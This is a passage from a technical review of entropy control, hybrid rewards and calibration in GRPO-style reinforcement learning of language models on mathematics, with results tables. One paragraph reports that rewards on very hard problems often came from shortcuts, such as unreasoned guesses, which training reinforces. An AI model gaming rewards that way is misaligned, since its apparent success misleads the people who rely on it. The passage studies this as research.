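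On a task the policy has mastered, this drift limits itself. Once the policy fails 5% of the time, 34% of groups of eight attempts contain a failure, and the rule counteracts the drift in those groups. On a task the policy almost never solves, nothing corrects the drift until an attempt succeeds. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that a bonus raised overall entropy without making the correct answers more varied, and that much of the added randomness went into incorrect answers.

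Even a success on a hopeless task can do harm. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty* found that rewards on very hard problems often came from shortcuts, such as answering a geometry problem with no reasoning. A single success among eight attempts gets an advantage of 2.65, so training strongly reinforces the guess. In runs that each trained on a single problem, easy and medium problems gave fairly stable results, but many hard problems lowered the model's performance, sometimes below its starting level. Neither a gate nor HERO would prevent this, because both rank every success above every failure.

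### What experiments show about the combination

No published study seems to have compared policy entropy under rule-only and hybrid rewards, or to have varied an entropy bonus and a hybrid reward in the same experiment. Tao and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward mainly by accuracy. The predictions above come from the formulas and are untested.

The closest evidence is a failed run in which neither the reward nor the entropy control had much effect. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with Clip-Cov on mathematics. Accuracy on MATH500 fell from over 60% to 0.2% within 400 steps, as responses began to reach the token limit without giving a final answer. During the collapse, most updates had no differences in reward and no tokens for Clip-Cov to restrain. A learned score could have rated these failed responses differently from one another, but it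 would have helped only if it gave higher scores to those closest to finishing.

*SCOPE-RL* (2026) measures how often a reward gives GRPO a learning signal, as the share of prompts whose attempts do not all receive the same reward. A hybrid reward can bring this share close to 100%, but so would random rewards, so a high share does not show that the updates are useful. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) comes close to combining the two tools by adding a diversity reward to the accuracy reward. When all attempts at a prompt are equally accurate, the advantages depend only on diversity.

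Developers can also avoid the problem of uniform groups. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes methods that predict and skip these groups, or build advantages from token entropy, as alternatives to DAPO's resampling. *Prompt replay* (2026) reuses prompts that recently gave mixed results. This greatly reduced the number of uniform groups and raised accuracy sooner without extra computation, but the baseline eventually caught up, so in that study uniform groups wasted computing time without lowering final accuracy. *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) adjusts the sampling temperature according to each prompt's history, and reports better average and majority-vote accuracy in mathematics. Unlike an entropy bonus, adjusting the temperature makes attempts more varied without rewarding the policy for being random.

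### Three causes of collapse and a simple correction

In tests on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Jin and colleagues identified three causes of falling entropy: the clip limits (covered in the section on collapse), repeated updates on the same batch, and a lack of variety in the training problems. Increasing the updates per batch from one to four lowered final entropy from 0.118 to 0.018 nats. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose slightly, from 44.1% to 45.0%, while pass@64 fell from 74.4% to 71.3%.

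The training problems came either from a random sample or from a few clusters of similar problems. Entropy was lower with the clustered problems at four of the five sizes. The finding that about 600 problems can replace 17,000 holds only for the clustered set, which reached 45.1%. A random set of the same size reached 41.2%.

Training on successful attempts alone produced the worst collapse, as Hao and colleagues had also found. Jin and colleagues therefore use positive-advantage reweighting, which multiplies the loss on tokens with positive advantages by a weight $w$. In the entropy-guided version, $w$ starts at 0 and stays between 0 and 1. It rises by 0.05 after each step where entropy is at least 0.2 nats and falls by 0.05 after each step where entropy is lower. So the policy learns only from failures at first, and successes count for more when entropy is high enough.

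The table compares this with other methods, all using four updates per batch. The last column averages pass@64 on a programming test and IF-Eval, an instruction-following test, neither of which resembles the training data.

| Method | Final entropy (nats) | Mathematics, single attempt (%) | Mathematics, pass@64 (%) | Other tasks, pass@64 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | not given | 20.4 | 68.4 | 55.3 |
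| GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 | 52.5 |
| Successes only | 0.015 | 42.3 | 67.7 | 52.5 |
| Failures only | 0.884 | 42.7 | 73.5 | 44.3 |
| Raised upper clip | 0.539 | 44.0 | 73.8 | 49.3 |
| Adaptive bonus, target 0.37 | 0.309 | 45.4 | 73.8 | 51.1 |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0 | 75.8 | 51.8 |
| Entropy-guided reweighting | 0.187 | 45.7 | 73.2 | 50.0 |

Reweighting controls entropy well, but its 0.7-point lead over GRPO is small for a comparison with one result per method. Entropy control affected pass@64 more, with most methods gaining two to five points in mathematics. They lost up to three points on the other tasks, and training on failures alone lost eight. Extra entropy seems to have preserved rare solutions in mathematics, which the model was trained on, but disrupted its other skills.

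Choosing which successful tokens to restrain mattered less than one would expect from Clip-Cov's design. When Jin and colleagues restrained the same share of tokens at random, single-attempt accuracy was 44.9%, almost the same as with Clip-Cov, but pass@64 was lower, at 73.1%.

Like Hao and colleagues, Jin and colleagues found only a weak correlation between changes in entropy and the covariance of log-probability and advantage, but they suspect that the optimiser is responsible. Yu and colleagues used the measured changes in the logits instead of the advantages and got a nearly perfect fit, predicting the direction of the entropy change in 42 of 44 cases. The two results are compatible because the covariance formula correctly converts logit changes into entropy changes, but advantages predict logit changes poorly.

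### Whether restoring entropy restores calibration

A calibrated model's confidence matches its accuracy, so 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Jin and colleagues used a looser test, comparing the average log-probability per token of correct and incorrect responses and counting a smaller gap as worse calibration. GRPO made Qwen2.5-Math-7B more confident in both kinds of response and narrowed the gap. An entropy coefficient of −0.001, which rewards entropy collapse, strengthened both effects, while coefficients of 0.001 and 0.002 weakened them. GRPO also made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct more confident and narrowed its gap.

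Part of this follows from the definition of entropy, because a policy with lower entropy must assign higher log-probabilities to its own responses. Halving every log-probability would halve the gap too, even though correct responses would be just as easy to distinguish from incorrect ones. The test also doesn't compare confidence with the share of correct answers. An entropy bonus therefore makes the model less confident, but this experiment can't show that its confidence becomes more accurate.

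*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) reports a more direct test of calibration, in which models were trained to predict uncertain outcomes, including the results of biological experiments. GRPO made the predicted probabilities overconfident, while PPO did not. Removing GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation fixed the overconfidence.

A simple case shows how this division can cause overconfidence. Suppose an event happens 70% of the time, and the reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. At a prediction of 0.7, a slightly higher prediction gains $1/0.7 \approx 1.43$ per unit when the event happens and loses $1/0.3 \approx 3.33$ when it does not. On average these cancel:

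$$0.7 \times 1.43 - 0.3 \times 3.33 \approx 0$$

The prediction therefore stays at 0.7. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the gain and the loss equally large, so the average push becomes $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$ and the prediction moves towards certainty. An entropy bonus would not correct this error, because it would make the model's stated numbers vary more without centring them on the right value.

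Low entropy is an unreliable sign of a correct answer. *EDGE-GRPO* (2025) found that many incorrect responses had low entropy and many correct ones had high entropy. Its method raises the advantage of confident correct answers and penalises confident wrong ones more heavily. This addresses misplaced confidence more directly than an entropy bonus, which lowers confidence everywhere.

### Solving more tasks or solving them more reliably

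Average accuracy (pass@1) and pass@k can favour different policies. If a policy solves a task with probability $p$ on each attempt, its pass@k on that task is $1-(1-p)^k$. A policy that solves each of ten tasks 30% of the time has a pass@1 of 30% and a pass@8 of 94%. A policy that always solves four of the tasks and never solves the other six scores 40% on both.

The reliable policy is better for someone who runs an agent once. The varied one is better if a program can check eight attempts and keep a good one, and if failed attempts do no damage. Only the varied policy can learn much from further training with a rule-based reward, because the training depends on differences in reward within a group of attempts. In groups of eight, every attempt would get the same reward in about 6% of the varied policy's groups and in all of the reliable policy's groups.

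Guessing can also raise pass@k. On a yes-or-no question, random answers have a pass@8 of 99.6%. A higher pass@64 under entropy control may therefore reflect lucky guesses as well as new solutions.

Raising entropy before reinforcement learning can improve both pass@1 and pass@k. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 50,000 correct solutions from a stronger model, selecting ones to which the smaller model assigned low probability. Averaged over six benchmarks, pass@1 was 26.2%, compared with 20.2% for randomly selected solutions, and pass@k was 69.0%, compared with 64.0% ($k$ was 128 on five benchmarks and 64 on the sixth). After reinforcement learning, pass@1 rose to 28.4%, compared with 22.7% for random selection, and pass@k fell to 68.2%, compared with 62.9%. The selection also favoured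 long solutions, so higher entropy may not explain the whole gain.

### Different strategies or different wording

Jin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.88 between entropy and the variety of responses across four entropy coefficients. They measured variety by the share of distinct sequences of up to five tokens, so two responses that explain the same method in different words count as varied.

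Yu and colleagues separate the possible sources of entropy. Let $Y$ be a complete response and $R$ the verifier's result, with success probability $p_+$ and failure probability $p_-$. Then

$$H(Y) = H(R) + p_+\,H(Y \mid R=1) + p_-\,H(Y \mid R=0)$$

The three terms measure uncertainty about success, variety among successes and variety among failures. *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a small example to show that policies with the same total entropy can differ in how varied their successes are. A narrow policy uses two correct methods with probabilities 0.49 and 0.01 and makes two kinds of mistake with probability 0.25 each. A broad policy uses each correct method with probability 0.25 and makes the two kinds of mistake with probabilities 0.49 and 0.01. Both are right half the time and have an entropy of 1.09 nats. In eight attempts, the narrow policy has an 8% chance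 of using its rarer correct method at least once, while the broad policy has a 90% chance for either correct method.

Failed responses had higher token entropy than successful ones in all 12 models that Yu and colleagues compared, although two of the differences could be due to chance. Average entropy can therefore fall because the model succeeds more often. If successes average 0.2 nats and failures 0.4, raising the success rate from 40% to 70% lowers the average from 0.32 to 0.26 nats without making either kind of response less varied.

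Yu and colleagues measured strategies directly by grouping valid correct solutions by their main mathematical idea. They used a model to do the grouping and checked its groupings against human judgements. They calculated the effective number of strategies, $e^{H}$, where $H$ is the entropy over the groups. Two equally common strategies count as 2, and a split of 90% to 10% counts as 1.38. The table shows how much of this number remained after training, with results on MATH500, all in per cent. Single-attempt accuracy uses the model's most likely response.

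| Method | 3B, single attempt | 3B, pass@64 | 3B, strategies kept | 7B, single attempt | 7B, pass@64 | 7B, strategies kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.6 | 92.8 | 100 | 36.0 | 94.8 | 100 |
| GRPO | 63.8 | 93.0 | 94.2 | 71.8 | 93.0 | 89.6 |
| DAPO | 64.4 | 91.2 | 91.1 | 77.2 | 92.6 | 88.8 |
| KL-Cov | 62.6 | 93.6 | 94.8 | 68.6 | 94.0 | 92.3 |
| Clip-Cov | 65.4 | 93.2 | 96.0 | 72.8 | not given | 93.5 |
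| EP-GRPO | 61.4 | 93.2 | 99.9 | 73.2 | 94.8 | 96.2 |
| GTPO | 61.0 | 85.6 | 83.7 | 71.0 | 89.6 | 85.9 |

GTPO, a GRPO variant that drove token entropy close to zero early on, lost the most strategies and the most pass@64. But the smaller Clip-Cov model also ended with one of the lowest entropies and kept 96% of its strategies. Token entropy near zero therefore seems to be a useful warning, but differences above that level are not very informative. Methods that kept more strategies tended to have higher pass@64, though this is based on one run each of six models at one size and five at the other. Yu and Li also helped create EP-GRPO, the method that kept the most strategies, so an independent test would be valuable.

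Other evidence is mixed on whether token entropy tracks variety in reasoning. In MiMO-VL-7B, a model that also reads images, *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that token entropy collapsed while variety in meaning stayed high. *Reasoning with Exploration* found higher token entropy in rare kinds of reasoning that emerged during training. These findings can both be true because average token entropy covers many routine tokens and few decisions. Suppose 5% of tokens are decisions with 1.5 nats of entropy each and the rest have 0.05 nats each. The average is about 0.12 nats. Making all the routine tokens certain lowers it by 39% without affecting any decision, while halving the entropy of the decisions lowers it by 31%. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) makes a related objection to the plain entropy bonus, that it also raises entropy at the routine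 tokens.

Measures of variety in meaning also need careful interpretation. Cao and colleagues calculate "semantic entropy" by grouping responses by their final answer. On a problem with one right answer, all correct solutions form a single group, so high semantic entropy mostly indicates disagreement about the answer and cannot detect different ways of reaching it.

Agents can vary their behaviour without becoming less certain about each token. Info-GRPO does this with seeds, and *RC-GRPO* (2026), which trains multi-turn tool-calling agents, does it by conditioning the policy on a reward level. In RC-GRPO's best setting, reward rose while entropy fell from 0.079 to 0.037 nats. With ordinary GRPO from the same starting model, higher entropy went with higher reward.

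### Longer answers and the judge's taste

Learned rewards can change how responses read without making them better. Pan and colleagues list length bias among the known faults of reward design, and warn that language models used as judges favour text like their own and are influenced by the order of the answers. Scoring each response separately avoids the order bias but not the others.

When every reply in a group has the same outcome, even a slight bias in the judge's scores can strongly affect training. Suppose four failed replies have 100, 200, 300 and 400 words, and the judge's scores rise by the same tiny amount with each extra 100 words. Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34 however small that amount is, and training pushes the agent towards longer failed replies.

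Responses can also grow longer without a judge, because GRPO averages the loss within each attempt. Every token of a failed 2,000-token attempt gets only a tenth of the penalty that it would get in a failed 200-token attempt, so training with rules alone can also favour long failures. The comparisons of hybrid designs in earlier sections mainly measured accuracy, so the size of any effect on length or style is unknown. DeepSeek-R1 ranked highly after adjustment for style, which suggests that people liked more than its presentation, but the ranking does not isolate the effect of the learned reward. Developers could measure that effect by training with and without the learned score under the same loss, then asking people to compare responses of similar length.

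A judge that consistently scores one correct method above another could also reduce the number of strategies the agent uses. When every attempt passes, a rule-based reward doesn't shift probability between correct methods. A gate or HERO ranks those attempts by the learned score, so the method the judge favours gains probability each time, even if the other is equally good. An entropy bonus of ordinary size would do little to prevent this, since its push in the drawer example was over a thousand times weaker than the judge's.
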